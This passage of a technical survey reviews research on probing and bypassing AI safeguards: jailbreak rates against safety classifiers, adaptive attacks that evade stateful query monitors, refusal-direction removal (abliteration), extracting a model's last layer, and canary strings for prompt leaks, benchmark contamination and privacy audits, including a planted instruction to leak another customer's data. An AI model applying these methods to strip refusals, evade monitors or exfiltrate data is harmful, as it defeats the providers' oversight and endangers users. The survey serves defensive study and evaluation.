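That attacker needs a surrogate that is right about borderline requests, which none of the three studies tested. A direct test would use a classifier whose verdicts the researchers could check, and would measure agreement separately for borderline and ordinary requests. Without such a test, the fourth premise, that an approximate copy is enough to weaken the protection, remains largely unproven for safety classifiers.

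### How often testers got past Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues measured bypass better when they compared four versions of Anthropic's classifier system by paying people to attack them. Testers had eight forbidden questions about weapons, and the researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack drew detailed enough answers to more than five. An answer was detailed enough if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer did.

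| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
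| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the previous generation's, but the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement could be partly luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

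The rate also depends on who is attacking. For the two-stage system, no participant in the paid program found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert testers outside the program found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. A rate per thousand attempts averages over skilled and unskilled attackers, although the skilled ones pose a greater risk to the provider.

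The savings in computation are much clearer. The final system uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation, mainly because the probe adds almost none. In a trial from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which needs more computation.

False refusals are harder to count, because some of the refused exchanges may have been harmful. The final system refused 0.05% of exchanges, so false refusals make up at most 0.05%, or 500 a day for a service with a million daily exchanges. That refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% of an earlier version that Anthropic described in 2025, but slightly higher than those of the two intermediate systems.

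All four systems judge each exchange without considering what the same person, or anyone else, asked before. A tester's earlier failures therefore don't affect how the classifier judges the next attempt. Yao and colleagues recommend monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries, and several research groups have built defenses that do this.

### Checking for similar queries

A stateful defense keeps a record of past queries and uses it to judge new ones. Researchers first developed the idea for image classifiers, where an attacker typically sends many slightly altered versions of one picture and watches how the label changes. The defense flags a new picture if it is too similar to an earlier one.

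*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes how these defenses developed. The original version kept a separate record for each account and banned the account after an alarm. Attackers can easily open new accounts, so later versions such as Blacklight compare each picture with those from all users and respond to an alarm by rejecting the query instead of banning the user. Blacklight stopped every standard attack its designers tried.

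Feng and colleagues then tested attacks that adapt to the defense. These attacks first inferred some of the defense's properties from its reactions, and they raised the success rate from almost zero to almost 100%. So a similarity check is itself a shared safeguard, and its alarms can help an outsider recover it.

False alarms limit these defenses as well. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyze a simple defense that sorts pictures into groups and raises an alarm when two fall into the same group. If F is the false-alarm rate, their argument limits the detection rate D to

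D ≤ 1 − m(1 − F)

Here m is the probability that an altered version of a picture lands outside the group, even when the original was at the group's center. If m is 0.3, a defense with no false alarms can detect at most 70% of altered pictures, and one with a false-alarm rate of 10% can detect at most 73%. Reducing false alarms therefore lowers the maximum detection rate. Hooda and colleagues tested two real defenses on up to a million images and found that whenever they adjusted a defense to detect more, it also raised more false alarms.

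Lee and colleagues' 2026 revision adds a condition, so the method now raises an alarm only if the queries are similar and the classifier's confidence drifts over the series. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, which tends to produce this drift. Stills from a security camera may look just as similar to each other, but the classifier's confidence in them should show no such trend.

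The researchers tested the new method against five kinds of attack on two image datasets. On average, it caught practically all the attack queries, and at most 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless. Up to 42% of the queries Blacklight flagged at its standard settings were harmless. When the researchers tuned Blacklight for accuracy, it raised no false alarms but caught only 54% to 67% of the attack queries. The new method also withstood the adaptive attack from 2023, though someone may yet design an adaptive attack against the drift test.

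Similarity between queries is a less useful clue in text than in images. After a wet week, hundreds of gardeners may ask about slugs in almost the same words, while one harmful request can take many different forms. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), the newest test on language models, found much the same result as the image research did in 2023. The defense stopped most standard attacks, but adapted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time.

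### Watching a conversation or an account

Some monitors add up the signs of harm across the turns of a single conversation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited this approach in 6,000 conversations with six models. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak (12%) and in 523 of the other 3,474 (15%), so an alarm was slightly more likely when no jailbreak had succeeded. Such monitors depend on harm scores rising once an attack begins, and in these conversations the scores apparently did not rise enough.

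Monitoring a whole account gives the provider more evidence, because mapping a classifier's boundary requires many blocked verdicts and ordinary users receive very few. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a customer with 1,000 exchanges would expect at most one block. The most informative queries are those with an even chance of being blocked, as active learning theory predicts, and 1,000 of them would produce about 500 blocks. That many blocks should be easy to notice if one account sends all the queries.

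Looking for less obvious patterns leads to false accusations. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a monitor catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 accounts, it will flag about 100 honest customers and, usually, the one attacker. Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts belongs to an attacker, so a provider that banned them all would mostly ban honest customers. Liang and colleagues point out another drawback of this kind of detection. The provider has to store the text of every user's queries.

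### Watching many accounts at once

An attacker can avoid standing out by using many accounts, each of which can look like an ordinary customer. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), Anthropic reported in 2026 that someone had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a related problem, cyberattacks divided among several accounts. The monitor groups similar activity from all users and adds up weak signs of suspicion within each group until there are enough for a language model to review the group. In simulated traffic, it caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and caused negligible delay for about 99% of requests.

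The advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew. In the main experiments, harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to one, and a large provider's ratio would be far higher. The monitor also looks for a harmful goal that a reviewer can recognize once the pieces are combined. Queries meant to map a boundary might not form such a recognizable goal, although many of them would trigger the classifier. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring batches of queries for this reason.

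Khilar studied campaigns to copy a model's abilities and asked what a provider could learn from the queries alone, without payment or network records to link the accounts. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts into real chat logs. In 17 weeks of logs not used to design the monitor, it caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none in earlier tests.

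Campaigns that mixed in ordinary questions were harder to catch, but one version of the monitor still found them in 50% to 96% of weeks. Hiding also made the answers less useful for copying. When Khilar trained small models on them, the campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. Khilar published all 184 predictions made before the experiments, including the 74 that were wrong, which makes the positive results more believable.

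Evidence accumulates for the provider here in much the same way as it does for an attacker. If a monitor produces one score a week, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks to detect a campaign. In this formula, α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and D measures how differently the scores are distributed with and without a campaign. With α at 1%, a D of 0.5 means about nine weeks and a D of 0.1 about 46. A campaign that imitates ordinary users more closely buys time, but it does not become invisible unless D falls to zero.

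But D can fall to zero if some honest customers behave exactly as the campaign does. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of weeks. Khilar shows that a test with a false-alarm rate of α can then catch the campaign at most α/π of the time. If the group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it will catch at most 10% of campaigns.

Such groups exist. When Khilar simulated a customer testing the model on a standard set of math problems from several accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for real copying. The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, whatever the reason. Safety researchers probing a classifier for mistakes would presumably look much like people who want to exploit those mistakes.

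Ordinary traffic also changes from week to week, which makes these monitors' calibration less accurate. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports false alarms on 0.3% of harmless traffic. But when Khilar tried the same method on successive weeks of real conversations, the false alarm rate was 11.6%.

Scale is the most serious obstacle for a large provider. The 50 fake accounts made up between 14% and 50% of each of Khilar's samples, but they would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. Khilar found no detector that was sensitive without raising too many false alarms when the share was 2.5% or lower.

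Query monitoring worked much better when the provider already knew some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the full set, but the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal alarm thresholds. A provider might identify the first accounts through a shared payment card or network address, then use the queries to find the rest.

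## Refusal directions and the access needed to find them

Monitoring queries cannot protect a model that runs on someone else's computer, because the developer never sees the queries. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can query it as often as they like, and the download includes the model's trained refusal behavior but not the provider's filters. Researchers have found that much of this refusal behavior corresponds to a simple pattern in the model's internal computations, which they call the refusal direction.

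### A difference between two averages

As a language model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. In a medium-sized model, each list has several thousand entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Requests that the model refuses tend to land in a different region from requests that it answers. The refusal direction is the difference between the two groups' averages:

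r = (average activations on refused requests) − (average activations on answered requests)

Suppose each list had only two entries. If the refused requests averaged (5, 2) and the answered ones (1, 2), the difference r would be (4, 0), so only the first number would be related to refusing. As in the watermark experiments, averaging tends to cancel what varies among the refused requests, such as whether they are about poison or forged checks, and leaves what the refusals have in common.

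However, these are averages of internal states, not outputs. A customer who asks the garden shop's assistant how to poison a dog sees the refusal but not the activations. Collecting a thousand refusals would give the customer more text to compare, but none of the numbers in the formula.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that suppressing the refusal direction inside a model makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, while amplifying it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether one direction accounts for every kind of refusal.

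### One shared part, many variations

Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. Some kinds concerned safety, such as refusing to write hate speech or help with a crime. Others had nothing to do with harm, such as refusing a request that lacks necessary information or asks for something the model cannot do.

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Google's Gemma 2, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several scored close to zero. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always score near zero, so 0.5 is a substantial similarity, but it is far below what one would expect if all 11 directions were estimates of the same one.

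Amplifying any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The researchers chose test prompts so that each model initially refused half of the harmless ones and half of those it should refuse. Strongly amplifying any one direction made Gemma 2 refuse more than 90% of both groups. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said it did not understand.

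Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as a single control on refusal. The figures at high strength are weak evidence for this, because differences between the directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, though the researchers report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. Removing the directions is a more informative test. The table shows what share of each model's refusals disappeared.

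| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from one kind of refusal | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| Computed from all 11 kinds mixed | 87% | 70% | 81% |

A direction computed from one kind usually left most refusals in place, while the mixed direction removed most of them. Simple geometry may explain why. Suppose each of the 11 directions is the sum of a part common to all of them and an equally long part of its own, at right angles to the common part and to the other individual parts. Any two directions then have a similarity of 0.5, about what the researchers found. Each direction has a similarity of 0.71 to the common part, but their average has a similarity of √(11/12), or 0.96, because averaging shrinks the individual parts and leaves the common part unchanged.

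The paper also reports that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the test behind the table, where the same direction removed only 2% to 14% of refusals. Even so, the three models clearly have a large shared component of refusal and other components that a single category's direction misses.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, made a more controlled comparison. They wrote 213 sets of four requests, with each set on a single topic and in nearly the same words. In one set, a model might have to decline to give an invented person's phone number because the model can't know it, and a real person's number because it is private. Each of these two requests had a harmless counterpart that the model should answer. This matching keeps differences in topic from being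 mistaken for differences in refusal.

Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, higher than most of the pairs in the 11-category study. Matching the wording may have raised these figures. The choice of layer would also have raised them, because Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions agreed best. They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common line, but this adds no new evidence because it can be calculated from the similarity s as √((1 + s)/2).

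The overlap was also asymmetric. A simple classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from activations was about 80% to 86% accurate at separating knowledge refusals from their harmless counterparts. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Studying only how a model refuses for lack of knowledge would reveal little about how it recognizes requests it should refuse on safety grounds.

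### Reasoning models and unfamiliar spellings

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so a refusal can form at many more points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 prompts, generating up to five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers across all of a prompt's chains, so whether the model would refuse was often still undecided when it began to reason.

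Small differences in the reasoning could determine whether a model complied or refused. In one model trained on another model's outputs, the researchers compared opening sentences with nearly the same meaning. Over 15 repetitions each, one opening led to almost complete compliance and another to refusal every time.

Removing a refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in models that do not reason. It also typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from the rest of what these models do. The four models are small by current standards. But reasoning has become common since the first refusal-direction experiments, so those experiments probably make the mechanism look simpler than it is in newer systems.

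The way a request is written also matters. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested whether a direction computed from one form of writing controls refusals in another. The directions largely did so across English, Arabic and Hindi in their usual scripts. In two models, the directions had similarities of 0.81 to 0.98, and removing one language's direction turned 33% to 92% of another's refusals into answers.

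The result was less consistent for requests rewritten in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters) or Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters). In Gemma 2 9B, removing the Arabic direction undid all 17 Arabizi refusals in the test, but removing the English direction undid only 12 of 41 Leetspeak refusals. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, removing the English direction undid almost none of the Leetspeak refusals, but this is weaker evidence because it undid only 22% to 30% of that model's refusals in ordinary English.

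The groups were small because the models often misunderstood the rewritten requests and replied about something else. Still, the Gemma result suggests that a model's refusals can depend on different internal patterns for different inputs. The first premise, that the safeguard is constant, holds for the weights but only partly for any one direction found in them.

### What an interface has revealed

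The activations of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, so an outsider would have to work backwards from its outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

They relied on the same fact that PILS later used to reconstruct prompts, that a model's token scores, z, come from a fixed matrix, W, and a list of only D activations, h:

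z = W · h

However large the vocabulary, the score lists therefore fill only a D-dimensional part of the space. Once an outsider has slightly more than D varied lists, further ones add no new dimensions. Their number reveals D, which was 2,048 for babbage, and the space they fill reveals W in the form

W′ = W · G

where G is an unknown matrix that mixes the columns of W. After allowing for this mixing, the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones.

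The recovered layer was a small part of each model. For comparison, the corresponding layer of the open model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the model's roughly 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer and found no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only D, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

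The attack needed the logit bias setting, as PILS does, and was about ten times cheaper if the interface also returned log-probabilities. OpenAI approved the experiments on its models in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterward. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

This falls well short of recovering a refusal direction. Joad and colleagues took theirs from around the middle of each model, many layers before the one that Carlini and colleagues extracted. Carlini and colleagues also prove that outputs cannot exactly determine even the last layer of a transformer with residual connections, the usual design for language models. Roughly speaking, rotating all the activations and adjusting the weights to match would leave every answer the same but change the refusal direction.

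No published experiment appears to have inferred a refusal direction from a model's outputs. Son and colleagues write that extending their method to closed models would require reliable output-based substitutes for activations, which they leave to future work. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) describes methods that represent each model by its answers to a set of questions. These methods can show which models behave alike, but not which activations are responsible.

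An outsider who learned a model's refusal direction could not use it directly, because a chat interface lets customers change the prompt but not the activations. By contrast, a forger who has a watermark key can use it without the provider's cooperation.

Attackers can also weaken the refusal direction's effect without finding it. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, examined six known kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them reduced activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Several of these jailbreaks require no access to a model's internals, so for a hosted model, bypassing the refusal direction is a more immediate danger than recovering it.

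### Every download shares the same internals

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can read and change its activations, so they don't have to infer anything from its outputs. Every unmodified copy has the same weights, so a refusal direction found in one works in all the others. The person who finds it can also publish a version of the model with that direction removed, a practice called abliteration.

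Recovery doesn't need much data either. Joad and colleagues computed each direction from a few dozen prompts of each type, while Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 texts to imitate a watermark. Reading the activations directly avoids most of the randomness that makes outputs less informative, so the third premise, that information accumulates over many outputs, hardly matters here.

Kerckhoffs wanted secrets that were easy to change, but a refusal direction in a published model is not secret, and the developer cannot change it in copies that people already have. A later release might refuse more robustly, but people can keep using the old one. Some owners train their copies further, which Joad and colleagues caution can substantially reorganize a model's internals. A direction computed from the original model may then fit poorly, but the owner can compute a new one from the retrained copy.

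### Spreading refusal over more of the model

Since the developer can't hide the direction or replace it, researchers have tried to make removing it less effective. One approach changes the wording of refusals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) argues that ordinary refusals are easy to isolate because they are short and alike. Its defense trains models to give a neutral overview of the topic, refuse, and explain why. Three small models trained this way still refused 91% to 97% of the time after attempted removal. The attack also nearly doubled the smallest model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

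Training on refusals that begin in different ways may help for the same reason. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken attacks that remove one direction.

In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to spread refusal over more neurons, the individual units whose activations make up the lists. During training, they switched off the neurons that contributed most to refusal, along with a random selection of others, so the models had to learn to refuse without them. They then attacked the trained models with 313 harmful prompts. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

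| Model and attack | Original model | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, neurons removed | 279 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal direction removed | 299 | 289 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, neurons removed | 176 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal direction removed | 133 | 17 |

The defense worked well against removing neurons, but for Qwen it did almost nothing against removing the direction. Xie and colleagues call this second result "competitive", which is true only because the other defenses they tried also failed. A likely explanation is that one direction can involve thousands of neurons, so spreading refusal over more neurons does not necessarily spread it over more directions.

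Much of the improvement against neuron removal also came from the extra refusal training. On Qwen, ordinary training or half of the new method alone reduced successful attacks from 279 to between 21 and 38. The full method reduced them to nine.

Coalson and Hong's method finds a refusal direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It does this for ten rounds, blocking all the earlier directions each time. When they removed all ten directions from a finished Llama 3 8B model, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, where each round of training had blocked only the latest direction, the rate rose to 97%. The test favors the defense because the training had specifically taught the model to refuse without those ten directions.

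Coalson and Hong mainly aimed to make models resist jailbreaks. With their defense, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, compared with 2.1% for the best existing defense. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The defense also made the models more cautious. On 50 harmless questions worded to resemble harmful ones, the original models complied with 92% on average and the defended ones with 80%. For Llama 2, compliance fell from 72% to 46%. Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models and warn that the method may not directly apply to them.

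Attackers who adjust to a defense succeed more often. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defense that adds a decoy signal, so that an attacker trying to compute the refusal direction finds and removes the decoy instead. When the attacker recomputed the direction to account for the decoy, the attack success rate returned to 65%. Another defense trained the model against simulated removal of the refusal direction, but between 49% and 68% of attacks still succeeded in its own evaluation.

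*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. Its defense makes the altered model give the attacker false information, rather than protecting the refusal direction. This could also mislead a safety researcher who removes refusal to find out what information a model contains.

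## Canary strings and what happens once they are known

Unlike a refusal direction, a canary string is easy to replace, but whether replacing it helps depends on its purpose. A developer may put one in a system prompt to detect leaks. The makers of a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, may publish one to ask companies not to train on the test. Researchers who audit a system's privacy may plant one in sensitive data and check whether the system reveals it.

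| Purpose of the string | Who needs to know it | How long it stays the same | What an outsider gains by learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prompt leaks | The developer's software | As little as one session | A string to keep out of answers until it changes |
| Keeping a benchmark out of training data | Every company that trains models | Permanently | A way to find the benchmark's documents, whether to exclude them or to use them |
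| Auditing privacy | The auditor | One audit | Before the audit ends, a way to pass by blocking that one string; afterwards, nothing |

### Leak alarms that stayed silent

Sixteen random hexadecimal digits have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so if the garden shop's software found such a string from the system prompt in an answer, the string would almost certainly have come from the prompt.

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source security tools then in early development. The test used a document assistant built on GPT-3.5 and 11 groups of 1,000 prompts that reliably made the assistant disclose its instructions. With default settings, Vigil's check caught none of these leaks. The paper's text reports the same result for Rebuff, but its table lists a 1% detection rate for four of the groups.

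The checks failed because the assistant disclosed its instructions without the canary. Both tools put the canary before the instructions, with special characters around it. Gakh and Bahsi suppose that the model did not count it as part of the "system instructions" or "initial prompt" that the attacker requested. Moving the canary between two sentences of the instructions did not help Vigil. After trying some prompts by hand, the researchers concluded that the model treated Vigil's special characters as comment marks, which indicate notes in code that the computer should ignore. This is plausible, but a test of the same canary without the special characters would have been more convincing.

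Rebuff's check improved greatly with an added instruction telling the model that the canary was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for the model's instructions. The check then caught 72% of leaks overall, and between 41% and 94% depending on the group. It did worst against the plainest requests. The change probably caused a few more false alarms. On 1,000 harmless prompts, the whole system with the revised canary raised 34 false alarms, of which Rebuff's other detectors can account for at most 28.

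With the added instruction, the check works only if the model follows that instruction, and many of these attacks try to make the model disregard its instructions. An ordinary canary doesn't have this weakness, because it should leak along with the surrounding text whether or not the model understands its purpose.

Vigil generates a new canary for every session, so anything an outsider learned in one conversation would be useless in the next. The check still caught nothing, and nobody had to recover the string for it to fail. Frequent replacement protects against people who know an old canary, but not against a model that leaves the canary out.

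A developer could instead compare each answer with the text of the system prompt. This works even if the canary is missing, although it takes more computation. Neither method catches a leak if the model gives its instructions in a disguised form.

The experiment provides little evidence of how often current models leak. Even in the same study, only about 2% of the 11,000 prompts worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both models are now old. A newer model might also be more likely to repeat the canary along with the rest of its prompt.

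### A string that has to be public

A benchmark loses much of its value if models have seen the questions during training, because a high score may then reflect memory. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks published in 2022, tried to prevent this with a public canary. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that each task contains the same long random identifier, which lets people detect whether a model has trained on the tasks. A company can also remove any document containing the identifier from its training data.

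The BIG-bench canary string has to be public and rarely change, because companies' filters look for a fixed string. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks built their own canaries around it so that existing filters would catch them too. An outsider who gets a model to recite the string has not breached anything, because it is already public.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a public canary works only if developers know about it and act on it. A developer who wanted to inflate a model's scores could use the string to find the tests, remove the string and train on the rest.

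The blog post says that canary strings caught on among benchmark makers, but *Excess Separability* (2026) says that they have not spread, and notes that MMLU, MATH and two other popular benchmarks have none. All four are older than the BIG-bench paper, so they are poor evidence of what benchmark makers have done since. Without a canary in these benchmarks, anyone who suspects that a model trained on them has to rely on indirect evidence.

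### What it means when a model recites a canary

GPT-4 is the clearest case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that parts of BIG-bench were "inadvertently mixed into the training set", and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its reported results. A later blog post, *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), reports that GPT-4-base, the model before its training as an assistant, could recite the BIG-bench canary and perfectly recalled large portions of code from four of the 19 tasks tested.

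*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists four other models that have reproduced the string: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes that Google probably trained Gemini on a broad set of benchmark data.

If a model that cannot search the web recites a canary string, the string must have been in its training data, because the model has practically no chance of guessing a long random identifier. But the string also appears in documents that contain no test questions, such as blog posts about AI evaluation, so reciting it does not prove that the model was trained on the tests. With GPT-4, the recalled code and OpenAI's own statement show that actual tests were in the training data.

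A model that cannot reproduce the canary string may still have trained on the tests. The string may have appeared too few times in its training data for the model to memorize it, or the copies of the tests it trained on may not have included the string.

Google ignores canaries but still tries to keep benchmarks out of its training data by searching for the text of their questions. In a reply to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, someone who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini's training argued that this method is stronger because it catches copies of a question with or without the canary. According to the post, the search misses benchmarks that Google did not think to look for, as well as discussions of a question that never quote it. A company could use both methods, since they catch different things, and Google's defender said they would prefer that.

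Anthropic does use both. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports the model's test results, describes three filters:

- one removes documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark
- one removes documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark
- one removes documents that contain known canaries, sometimes along with associated documents

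Yet Opus 4.5 is among the models that can recite the BIG-bench canary. It is unclear how the string got through Anthropic's filters, though Anthropic acknowledges that unusual formatting can hide a document from them. So a model's ability to recite a canary does not show that its developer ignored the string.

Rephrased tests are a bigger problem for canaries, because people who rewrite a question rarely copy the string. Anthropic found rephrased questions and solutions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still in the training data after filtering. On one problem, Opus 4.5 worked out a fraction whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671. It then gave the sum as 237, which is the correct answer but does not follow from its work. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorization. It recommends attaching canaries to models' benchmark answers as well as to the benchmarks themselves.

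### Exact matches and near misses

A model may also recite a canary with a character missing or changed, so someone has to decide what counts as a match. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, first looks for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then compares the canary, t, with every stretch of the model's output of the same length, w, using the formula

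similarity = 1 − lev(w, t) / max(|w|, |t|)

Here lev is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, and the bars denote length. AgentFairBench's canary has 28 characters, so a copy with one wrong character scores 27/28, or 96%.

The benchmark uses the same canary in its public files and in a private set of test items. If a model recites it, the developer may have trained on the public files. If the developer never had access to those files, the private items must have leaked, but a company that trains on a large part of the web may not be able to show that the public files were not in its training data. Using a different string for the private items would separate the two cases.

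Benchmark makers sometimes need a secret canary as well. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes hiding random values in the test environments of AI agents, where an agent solving the task honestly has no reason to look. If the agent reproduces one, it has probably been looking for the answers. The values must stay hidden and should vary between tests, because an agent that already knew one could avoid repeating it.

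### Planting a marker to measure a leak

Privacy researchers plant canaries for a different reason, to find out how much a system reveals about its data. A string that appears nowhere else gives them an unambiguous sign of a leak. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) inserted random sequences into training data to measure how well language models memorized them. Two models with nearly the same accuracy differed significantly in how much they memorized, so accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. Memorization began early in training, and common methods for preventing a model from fitting its data too closely did not stop it.

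*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to private data placed in a prompt. The garden shop, for example, might include old customer emails in its prompt to show the assistant how to reply. Before each run, a fair coin flip decides whether a canary replaces one of the private examples. The auditor then guesses from the system's output whether the canary was there. Accuracy of 50% is no better than chance and means the audit detected no leak, while 100% means the output always reveals whether the canary was present.

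This can test a mathematical promise called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the promise is that replacing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The developer's proof gives an upper limit on ε, and the audit gives a lower one:

ε ≥ max( ln(TPR/FPR), ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) )

TPR is the share of runs with the canary in which the auditor detects it, and FPR is the share of runs without the canary in which the auditor wrongly reports it. If these are 90% and 10%, ε must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so a developer's promise of an ε of 1 would be wrong.

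The canary has to stay the same from run to run so that the evidence accumulates, and the auditor needs many runs. If the auditor made no false reports in 50 runs without the canary, the formula would give an infinite ε, even though an auditor whose actual rate of false reports is 5% would get that result about 8% of the time.

Choi and colleagues tested random hexadecimal strings, rare words and obviously false statements as canaries on three language models. The random strings were the most reliable. The measured leakage rose with the ε in each method's privacy guarantee, as it should, and the existing methods either leaked the sensitive information completely or made the assistant much less useful. These are worst-case results, since a random string stands out far more than a customer's email would. For the differentially private methods, the auditor also saw an intermediate result that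 an ordinary customer would not.

Random strings are useful because a system is very unlikely to produce one by accident. If a marker is less distinctive, researchers can check for accidents by running the same test without it. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) paired 288 runs that contained a marker with 288 controls that did not. The markers were readable, numbered labels, which a model might conceivably have made up. None appeared in any control, so when a marker did appear in the other runs, it had almost certainly come from the marked text.

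In one of their tests, a model received documents from two customers and a question about only one of them. The other customer's document contained the marker and an instruction to reveal it. With no defense, the marker leaked in three of 16 runs. Placing boundary marks around the documents, with a note that the text inside was only data, did not help. The marker then leaked in nine of 16 runs, though the sample is too small to show that the boundary marks made leaks more likely. Removing the other customer's material before the model could read it reduced the leaks to zero.

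Alpay and Alpay caution that although a marker in the output proves a leak, a missing marker does not rule one out. If the model had described the other customer's document in its own words, their test would have recorded no leak.

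## Adding noise versus drawing a new secret

Vigil's canary changes every session, so an old one is useless to an attacker. A provider can instead keep the safeguard fixed and randomly vary the responses. Both are randomized defenses, but they protect against different things, and random responses can help an attacker.

### Three designs

Suppose a filter gives every request a harm score from 0 to 100, and a question about slug pellets gets a 30. If customers can see the score, the provider may want to disguise it. In the table, f(x, s) is the response to input x under the secret safeguard s, and t is the request number.

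| Design | Response to request t | What asking again reveals |
|---|---|---|
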